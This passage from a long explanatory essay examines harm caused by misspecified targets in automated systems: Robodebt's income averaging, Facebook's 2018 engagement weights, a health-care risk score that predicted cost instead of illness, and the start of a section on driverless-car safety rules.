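|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Human Services continued to develop the proposal |
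| February 2015 | A briefing told the responsible ministers, Scott Morrison and Marise Payne, that the law would have to change | Morrison approved further work. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and said that no new law was needed |
| December 2016 | The Australian Council of Social Service, a charity body, wrote to the human services minister about inaccurate debts | The minister, Alan Tudge, changed some procedures but kept averaging |
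| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | Human Services neither appealed nor changed the rule |
| August 2018 | A law firm, Clayton Utz, told Social Services in a draft that the method was not permissible | Officials never had the advice finalised or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors found no legal basis for relying on averaging when earnings were uneven | Human Services took five months to brief the Solicitor-General |
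| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averages alone could not establish a debt | The government stopped relying on them alone in November |

The people running Robodebt had the information they needed, unlike the clinic's director, who saw reports only on empty slots. But several of them kept it from others who might have acted on it.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in early 2017. Social Services first supplied a new legal opinion that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", but not the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over and said Human Services had since changed the process to let recipients correct the figures. The Royal Commission found this false, because the plan had included that opportunity from the start. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the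 scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited that report against critics for the next two years.

Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. When the tribunal overturned a debt, Human Services complied in that case but went on averaging other people's pay. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily use them. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department used other evidence to recalculate the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging.

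### Was the harm unintended?

The software sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted one job twice because the employer's name differed between two sets of records. Even if programmers had fixed all these ordinary faults, the honest worker in the example would still have owed A$5,525, because the code averaged that worker's pay as officials had specified.

The Royal Commission did not conclude that officials set out to charge people money they did not owe. In that sense the false debts were unintended, but anyone who had read the 2014 analysis could foresee them. Calling them a "side-effect" also understates their role, because they helped the scheme towards its target. A false debt, once paid, counted as a saving just as a real one did, and the Royal Commission concluded that the promised savings were impossible without averaging. At the invented clinic, by contrast,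 a poorer patient's long wait did nothing to improve the director's figures.

The harm was also avoidable by Floridi and colleagues' test, because the old process recovered overpayments without causing it. Officers checking 20,000 files a year would never have got through the 866,857 discrepancies that Robodebt was supposed to review, but the Royal Commission thought that the files already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money. Many of the remaining discrepancies were small or were not overpayments at all.

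Officials mainly argued that they used averaging only as a last resort, when people had not taken the chance to provide better information. Human Services' chief lawyer added that a decision-maker may rely on the best available evidence. But a person's failure to respond is not evidence of what they earned in a particular fortnight, and the best available evidence can still be too weak to prove a debt.

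Morrison argued in his defence that averaging was an established practice. The department had used it before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that earnings had been regular. Morrison gave evidence that officials had told him the method proposed in the briefing was established practice, but the Royal Commission rejected this evidence as untrue. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) replies that the National Anti-Corruption Commission's later investigation supports his account.

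Ministers also argued that they had relied on their departments. This is a strong defence for Payne, since the Cabinet proposal contained an assurance that nothing would change in how the department assessed income, and the Royal Commission accepted that she was entitled to rely on it. But the Commission thought Morrison should have asked why the proposal he took to Cabinet said no change in the law was needed, when a briefing he had signed weeks earlier called for one. The National Anti-Corruption Commission instead attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

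Stuart Robert, the minister responsible in 2019, said Cabinet solidarity had required him to defend the scheme in public. The Royal Commission answered that this duty does not extend to quoting statistics a minister knows cannot be right.

### Courts, compensation and corruption findings

Deanna Amato's case settled the law in November 2019, when the government conceded and the Federal Court declared that averaged pay could not on its own establish a debt. That month other recipients began a class action. The government announced refunds in 2020 and settled the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start. Group members received about A$112 million in 2022, which Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* compares to interest on the money they had repaid.

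The Royal Commission recommended that when the government automates decisions, it should give people a clear way to seek review and should publish its business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. An expert who could see the averaging rule could have found the false debt in the example with simple arithmetic. The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter.

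In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a Human Services manager, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions they had made to investigators would not be admissible in a criminal trial.

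On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement, which adds A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, as Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, so the average payment will be about A$3,800. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027. Claimants who asked for an individual assessment of their losses will wait until at least mid-2028.

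## Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed ranking

In January 2018 Facebook (now Meta) set its engineers the target of making the news feed, the personal stream of posts that each user scrolls through, favour "meaningful social interactions". Nobody could check this target against a definite figure, as Robodebt's averages could be checked against what each recipient had earned each fortnight. Within a year, the company's own researchers were warning that the new ranking rewarded outrage.

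### The announced purpose

Mosseri (2018), then head of the news feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. Posts from friends and family would take priority over those from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2018) that product teams would shift their focus from "helping you find relevant content" to helping people interact. He said that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

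Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports, based on internal documents, that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. The change could serve both purposes only if the interactions that bring people back are also the ones they find meaningful.

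### How the ranking works

A user has more than a thousand posts a day that the feed could show. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, describe how Facebook puts them in order:

1. Software collects the posts that the user's friends, groups and pages have shared since the last visit, along with some older ones the user has not seen.
2. A small model cuts these to about 500.
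3. Larger models predict how likely the user is to like each post, comment on it and so on. The system combines the predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score.
4. A last pass mixes the types of post, so that the user does not get several videos in a row.

In simplified form, the score in the third step is

$$S=\sum_a w_a\,p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the predicted chance that the user takes action *a*, and $w_a$ is the weight of that action. The models learn the chances from past behaviour, but people at Facebook choose the weights. Better predictions therefore cannot correct a bad choice of weights.

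Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* gives the weights at launch, taken from an internal note. The table applies some of them, with invented probabilities, to a cousin's photo of a new baby and a political post that is likely to start an argument.

| Action | Weight | Chance for the photo | Chance for the political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40% | 5% |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 | 10% | 10% |
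| Reshare without added text | 5 | 0% | 4% |
| "Significant" comment, of roughly five words or more | 30 | 2% | 8% |
| **Score** | | **1.50** | **3.15** |

The user is eight times as likely to like the photo, but the political post scores more than twice as high. Three quarters of the political post's score comes from comments, and a comment insulting a relative earns the same 30 points as one congratulating the parents.

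Facebook also multiplied the points according to how close the people interacting were, by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. If friends count in full, an argument among friends scores 3.15, one among group members 1.58, and one among strangers 0.95. The multiplier would keep an argument among strangers below the baby post, but not an argument among friends. The real system had thousands of other inputs, so these figures only illustrate the incentive and do not reconstruct anyone's feed.

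Facebook chose the weights in just over a month. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many put a low value on having their posts reshared. The company also examined experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used them to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. A weight based on that prediction reflects how well a comment keeps people posting, which was the commercial purpose. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

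### Outrage and political parties

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook by email. A BuzzFeed list of things that white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

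A Facebook researcher found in November 2018 that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The correlation does not prove that negative comments caused the clicks, since a contentious story can attract both. But it suggested that publishers could profit from contention.

Political parties also said the new ranking encouraged negative posts. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in negative campaigning, and parties in Taiwan and India had similar complaints.

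These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that campaigns negatively has a reason to blame Facebook. Outside data don't settle the matter. Hagey and Horwitz cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent in 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence, before the ranking changed. The complaints are still fairly credible because they came from several countries and match the effects one would expect from the weights.

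The effects of the change also illustrate Goodhart's law, usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". Comments may have been a reasonable proxy for meaningful contact when people were not trying to collect them. Ranking by predicted comments favoured posts that drew many comments but little meaningful contact, such as arguments, and publishers and political parties responded by producing more of them. Some users posted a single full stop as a comment to push a post up the feed. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook counted such a comment as equal to 15 likes until 2020.

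Merrill and Oremus focus on the "angry" emoji, which counted as five likes from 2017. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that Facebook gave the same weight to all five new emojis, so it had not singled out anger for promotion. Weekly totals in a 2020 document support this objection: 429 million angry clicks, 11 billion "love" clicks and 63 billion likes. At the original weights, angry clicks would have supplied under 2 per cent of the points from these three reactions. But in 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news.

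### Changing the weights

Facebook cut all the emoji reactions to four points in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it reduced "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. In 2019, staff had proposed treating the emotions differently, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute. Metz quotes a July 2020 document in which employees asked the communications team whether zero or half a point for anger would be more "externally defendable".

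After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. By Floridi and colleagues' test, this part of the harm was avoidable, since a comparable ranking performed the same function without it. However, the change left most of the incentive to start arguments in place. If the political post's reactions are all angry, the photo's are all "love", and the other weights stay the same, the political post still scores 2.65 to the photo's 1.20.

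Facebook's treatment of reshares was harder to change. The ranking raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that weakening this boost for political and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made this change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed going further. By her account, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interactions metric, which Facebook had introduced to improve well-being.

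One of Facebook's safeguards also failed on posts with very high scores. When software identified a post as harmful, Facebook could halve its score, which worked for an average post with a score of a few hundred. But in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, so a post could still appear at the top of the feed after its score was halved.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but employees made a narrower claim in the internal memos, that the ranking had made politics and news on Facebook worse. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent and that the company had a team to limit the damage.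 A spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had tested the new metric three times before launch and that it was not a "sea change", because earlier rankings had also counted likes, comments and shares. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

### Turning the ranking off

The internal documents are better evidence of what the ranking promoted than of how it affected people's politics. Outside researchers have studied those political effects in experiments, but they compared later versions of the feed with alternatives, so they did not isolate the effect of the 2018 change.

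The largest of these experiments took place during the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, randomly assigned some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. More than 20,000 people on each platform took part for three months. Those with the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content. However, the researchers found no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Related experiments removed reshares or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) notes that these also left polarisation unchanged.

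Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in 2024 that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, during the experiment. The experiment may therefore have compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that restricted misinformation more than usual. An experiment that changes the feed for a few thousand people also cannot measure how the ranking has changed what everybody posts. If a party makes 80 per cent of its posts negative to suit the ranking, its followers will see those posts in a chronological feed too.

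A later experiment suggests another reason why turning the algorithm off had no effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. They assigned the feeds at random, so some people kept the feed they already had and others switched.

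People who switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed did not change their views. Among the roughly 1,200 participants who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Affective polarisation did not change in either direction.

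Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative activists, and some users began to follow them and kept seeing their posts after the algorithm was turned off. If so, an experiment that only turns an algorithm off will underestimate its influence. But the people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The researchers also relied mostly on self-reports to measure compliance.

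The shift to the right may be specific to X, whose owner, Elon Musk, can change its algorithm at will, but it began before he took over. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Twitter's own staff, with about two million users, in which the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources. The staff found no such advantage for extreme groups.

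### What users say they want

Defenders of engagement ranking argue that people engage with what they want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

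Differences are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 SD) than the chronological ones, and they made readers feel worse about their opponents (0.17 SD). Users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly more overall (0.06 SD), but liked its political tweets less (0.18 SD). Engagement was therefore a poor proxy for what people said they wanted, at least for politics.

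Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. Its tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because the feed dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a larger pool might have offered more civil tweets from the other side. They also measured users' reactions immediately after reading, and those reactions may not last.

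### Re-ranking hostile posts

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), later published in *Science*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the position of hostile political posts on X. Their browser extension intercepted the feed, and a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. It flagged posts that expressed at least four. The 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the study each took part for ten days in summer 2024, and their feeds stayed unchanged for the first three.

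Moving flagged posts down made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Adding more of them made people 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each shift equals about three years of the long-term change in American attitudes. The effect is less secure than that comparison suggests, because the interval almost reaches zero and the final survey came only a day after the experiment. Neither change significantly affected how much people used X.

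Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last. From September 2024 to February 2025, they gave 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit either the normal feed or one of five alternatives, which included favouring constructive posts and adding news from varied sources. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap in users' warmth towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees.

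People with the alternative feeds spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook but 0.32 more on X, so less divisive ranking does not necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform. However, they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Their well-being, news knowledge and support for partisan violence did not detectably change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones, so changing every feed could have a larger effect.

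These experiments show that engagement ranking can promote angrier and more partisan posts than people's choice of accounts alone would, and that the amount of hostile content in a feed slightly affects how people feel about their opponents, but they do not show that Facebook's 2018 change made any country more polarised. *Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that such long-term effects are hard to measure because companies often test the parts of a system separately, users and software keep changing each other's behaviour, and the system may have changed by the time a study is finished.

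### Functional misalignment

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues more broadly that polarisation, poor adolescent mental health and other apparent harms of social media have a common structural origin. She calls it functional misalignment, a systematic mismatch between the predictable behaviour that algorithms optimise for and the human goals that their predictions are meant to serve. She regards the harm as an unintended result of systems working as designed, and proposes three mechanisms.

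Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so an algorithm that learns from behaviour mostly learns about reactions. The ranking and people's behaviour also influence each other in a feedback loop. Across millions of people, these loops produce collective effects that nobody chose, such as hostility between groups.

Lerman's clearest evidence for the loop comes from MusicLab, an experiment in which people chose among songs by unknown artists. When a website ranked the songs by earlier downloads, a few became far more popular than the rest, but these hits varied widely between identical copies of the site. A song's quality, measured by its popularity when people could not see the rankings, poorly predicted its success. The site did not predict individual users' tastes, so a popularity list alone can lead people to download different songs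 from the ones they would otherwise have preferred.

The evidence from political feeds fits the theory less well. Milli and colleagues found that users disliked the political tweets chosen for them, which supports the first mechanism. But the tweets those users said they wanted still included attacks on their opponents, so they seem to want some of the hostility even on reflection. Piccardi and colleagues also found that flagged posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, which is hard to explain if algorithms promote hostility because it gets the strongest reactions. The third mechanism is the least tested, because these experiments changed individuals' feeds, not a whole society's. Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes the harm to mental health.

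The theory also does not address whether a harm was avoidable. Facebook could set the angry emoji's weight to zero without losing activity, but it feared that weakening the boost for reshares would reduce engagement. Functional misalignment describes both cases equally well, but the company had to choose between its two purposes only in the second.

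## A health-care risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

American hospitals use a risk score to choose patients for extra care. The evidence about it is better than the evidence about Facebook's ranking, because independent researchers obtained the score's inputs and outputs, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records. Outsiders judging Facebook's ranking had to rely on internal documents and on experiments with later feeds.

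### The score and the programme

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complicated illnesses. Dedicated nurses help coordinate each patient's treatment, and clinics keep extra appointments for patients in the programme. Places are expensive, so health systems use software that scores patients' risk to decide whom to consider. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used scores. According to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*, it was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

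The software uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs, but not race. It predicts how much the patient's medical care will cost in the following year. At the hospital in the study, it automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th, it prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolment.

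The programme was for the patients with the greatest need, on the assumption that they would benefit most. It used predicted cost as a proxy for that need. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue against attributing this choice to naivety, since much health data exists to support billing. Predicting cost was also normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

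### Equal scores, unequal illness

Obermeyer and colleagues used the 2013 to 2015 records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients. Among patients with the same score, they compared the number of chronic conditions active in the year the score was meant to predict. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

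Yet the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Anyone who checked the score only against actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

Two invented patients show how both results can be true. Ann and Ruth each have diabetes, high blood pressure, heart failure and kidney disease. Ann has a car and paid sick leave, sees her specialists on time, and costs her insurer $2,500 a year per condition, or $10,000 in all. Ruth loses a day's pay for every appointment, so she skips some, and costs $2,000 per condition, or $8,000. If the score predicts both totals exactly and the programme takes everyone whose predicted cost is $10,000 or more, Ann gets a place and Ruth doesn't.

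In general, a patient who costs *k* dollars per condition reaches a cut-off of *T* dollars with *T*/*k* conditions. Ruth would need a fifth illness to get Ann's score. Predicting her cost more accurately can't help her, because the prediction is already perfect. Although the calculation never uses race, it will produce a racial gap if Black patients are more often in Ruth's position.

Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Comparing simple averages would have hidden this, because Black patients had more illnesses and so cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540). They spent less on specialists and planned surgery, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the causes include practical barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and worse relations between Black patients and the health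 system. They cite a trial in Oakland in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

The gap extended beyond one hospital. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) reports that in the highest-spending group of a national survey, Black people cost slightly more than white people but were considerably sicker.

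### What the 46.5 per cent means

Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those with risk scores above the 97th percentile. In the study's best-known simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above this threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5 per cent.

The paper's abstract describes the 46.5 per cent figure as "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which is easy to misread. It is the percentage of selected patients who are Black, not the percentage of Black patients whom the programme selects, and it applies only at the 97th percentile. The simulation added only Black patients, although some white patients below the threshold were presumably sicker than some patients above it. It also used illnesses that doctors recorded after the software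 had produced the score. The figure therefore measures how large the gap was, but it is a poor forecast of whom a better algorithm would select.

### Changing the target

For that forecast, the researchers trained three new models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models used the same inputs, which again excluded race, and differed only in what they were trained to predict. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table gives the share of each outcome that the highest-scoring 3 per cent of patients accounted for, and the share of those patients who were Black.

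| What the model predicted | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The selected patients' share of all spending fell by about a quarter, while their share of chronic illness rose by 41 per cent. Their share of avoidable costs, the spending a care programme has the best chance of preventing, stayed almost the same, so even a hospital that mainly wanted to save money would have had little to lose by switching.

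This is unusually direct evidence that a side-effect was avoidable. The children's hospitals in Pittsburgh and Seattle differed in too many ways for a clean comparison, but here the patients, inputs and training method stayed the same. The maker then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the maker and the researchers changed the target to an index that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to build on this in a future version. Because all these tests used past records, they show that different patients could have been selected, but they do not show whether anyone's care improved.

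### Inputs, diagnoses and other targets

Obermeyer's team later wrote a guide, the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which warns that a score aimed at a biased proxy will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include" (quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, 2021). That is right as a warning to people who think leaving out race is enough, but the choice of inputs can still make the bias better or worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) describes simple and complex models that predict future cost, tested on whether patients had at least three chronic diseases the next year. Leaving out some predictors made the selection more accurate and more equitable. An input such as past spending helps a model predict the part of future cost that depends on access to care, which should not count toward a patient's score.

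Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, tested two cost-predicting models from their own firm, a rival of the score's maker, on patients in Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. In the top 3 per cent of scores from one model, white patients averaged 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients 21.5. Rode and Leida think it helped that their models ignore past costs, but their figures suggest a simpler explanation. In the age-matched sample, Black patients had about as many recorded conditions as white patients (9.4 against 9.3) and cost 7 per cent more, so by this measure cost did not understate their illness to begin with. Rode and Leida also acknowledge that the test could not count undiagnosed conditions.

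Undiagnosed illness is a problem for the proposed remedy too, because a model that predicts recorded conditions may partly predict who gets a diagnosis. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, studied this problem with data from UK Biobank, a British research project that tested every participant's blood whether or not a doctor had asked for it. Of the participants whose results were in the range for anaemia, 62 per cent had no record of the condition. For diabetes the figure was 19 per cent. Among participants without a diagnosis, models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23 to 29 per cent fewer of the people whose results were in the range for disease than models trained on the blood tests did.

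The direction of the error is hard to guess in advance. In the British data, doctors recognised anaemia more often in non-white participants and in those from the most deprived areas. By contrast, *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows that a model trained to predict a doctor's diagnosis of diabetes underestimated the risk for every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Obermeyer and colleagues had blood tests to support their count of conditions, so their main finding is more reliable than it would be with the count alone. But a hospital that adopts the number of diagnoses as its target may not have removed the bias.

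Checking a target for bias does not always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as targets, using records from only 1,024 patients. The method could help choose the least biased target.

### The maker and the regulators

Optum thanked the researchers for confirming that its model predicted cost well, but called their conclusions "misleading". Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that the company said the cost model was one of many elements in choosing patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

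The hospital's enrolment records allow a partial test of that defence. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. In a simulation that selected randomly among patients with the same scores, the figure was 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. When the simulation instead chose the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level, it was 26.9 per cent. The doctors' judgement therefore did very little to correct the score's bias, although the simulations leave out things doctors may have known, such as which patients were willing to take part.

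UnitedHealth argued instead that predicting cost was what the model "was designed to do". That is true of the model's specification, but it does not answer the objection that hospitals were using the score to find patients who needed help. A company that sells a cost forecast for that use shares responsibility for the difference between cost and need.

On 25 October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. In July 2024 the state issued guidance for insurers in general. According to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*, they must test AI systems and outside data for unfair discrimination, and look for a less biased alternative if a system affects one group disproportionately. This is close to a legal duty to check whether a side-effect is avoidable, but the guidance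 covers underwriting and pricing, not the choice of patients for extra care. Insurers use algorithms much more widely. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, one insurer said they were part of "almost every aspect of our business", including care management.

### Predicting need and improving health

Even a score that predicted illness perfectly might not help patients if the programme did not work or worked best for other patients. Obermeyer and colleagues described care management programmes as widely considered effective. Eleven weeks later, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, published a trial of a celebrated one in Camden, New Jersey. After patients with repeated hospital stays went home, nurses, social workers and health workers visited them. The trial randomly assigned 800 patients to the programme or to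 ordinary care.

Within 180 days, 62.3 per cent of the programme's patients were back in hospital, compared with 61.7 per cent of the control group. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of nearly 8. Comparing the programme's patients before and after they joined would have suggested a fall of 38 points, but the control group improved by a similar amount, because people tend to get better anyway after an unusually bad period.

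Obermeyer studied a different programme from Camden's, and such programmes may have benefits other than fewer readmissions. In *Ambulatory Intensive Care for Medically Complex Patients at a Health Care Clinic*, a trial among homeless patients, intensive outpatient care did not reduce hospital stays over six months, but patients rated their own health and social functioning higher. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, reanalysed the Camden data and found fewer readmissions among patients who participated more. This is weaker evidence than the original comparison, because the level of participation was not randomised and several of the researchers worked for the organisation that ran the programme.

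The choice of patients matters even when a programme does work. Let *Y*(0) be the number of hospital stays a patient would have without the programme, *Y*(1) the number with it, and *x* what the hospital knows about the patient. Two quantities could then decide who gets a place:

$$\text{risk}(x)=E[Y(0)\mid x]\qquad\text{benefit}(x)=E[Y(0)-Y(1)\mid x]$$

Suppose patients in one group would average 0.80 hospital stays without help and 0.78 with it, while patients in another would average 0.40 without help and 0.20 with it. A hospital that can help 100 patients and selects them by risk would choose them all from the sicker group and prevent two stays. Selecting by benefit would prevent 20. Liu and colleagues describe a real case, an American scheme that required some unemployed people to take training. Officials used a model to select the people likely to stay on benefits longest, but predicted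 duration was generally unrelated to how much the training helped.

Liu and colleagues accept that there can be good moral reasons to put the sickest first anyway, provided that institutions argue for them openly and don't present them as efficiency. Benefit is also much harder to estimate than risk, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme. Past records are a poor substitute for an experiment, partly because the programme changes them. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) reanalyses the data that Obermeyer's team released and reports that cost misclassifies patients' need at quite different rates inside and outside the programme. Closer supervision may lead to more treatment and so to higher bills. If so, a patient who gets a place this year will have a higher risk score next year, whether or not the programme helped.

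## Driverless cars that followed their safety rules

A driverless car acts on its predictions within a fraction of a second, so its designers have to decide in advance what it should do after a collision or when its predictions are uncertain. Usually they program it to stop, pull over or request help from a person. In San Francisco in 2023, a car following its pull-over rule dragged an injured pedestrian along the road. During a power cut in the same city in 2025, a rule about requesting help left cars standing at dark traffic lights.

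### Hazards without a malfunction

The car industry has separate standards for parts that malfunction and for designs that fall short even when nothing malfunctions. According to Validas' *What Is ISO 21448?*, the standard for malfunctions, ISO 26262, covers random hardware failures and systematic faults, which are mistakes in design or manufacture.

ISO 21448 covers "the safety of the intended functionality". ISO (2022), the international standards body, defines this as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from "functional insufficiencies". These may lie in the specification of what the vehicle should do, or in the specification or performance of the systems that do it. For example, low sun can blind a camera that is working properly. A second camera of the same type would help if the first one broke, but itemis, a software firm, points out that it would have the same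 performance limit. A different kind of sensor might help in low sun.
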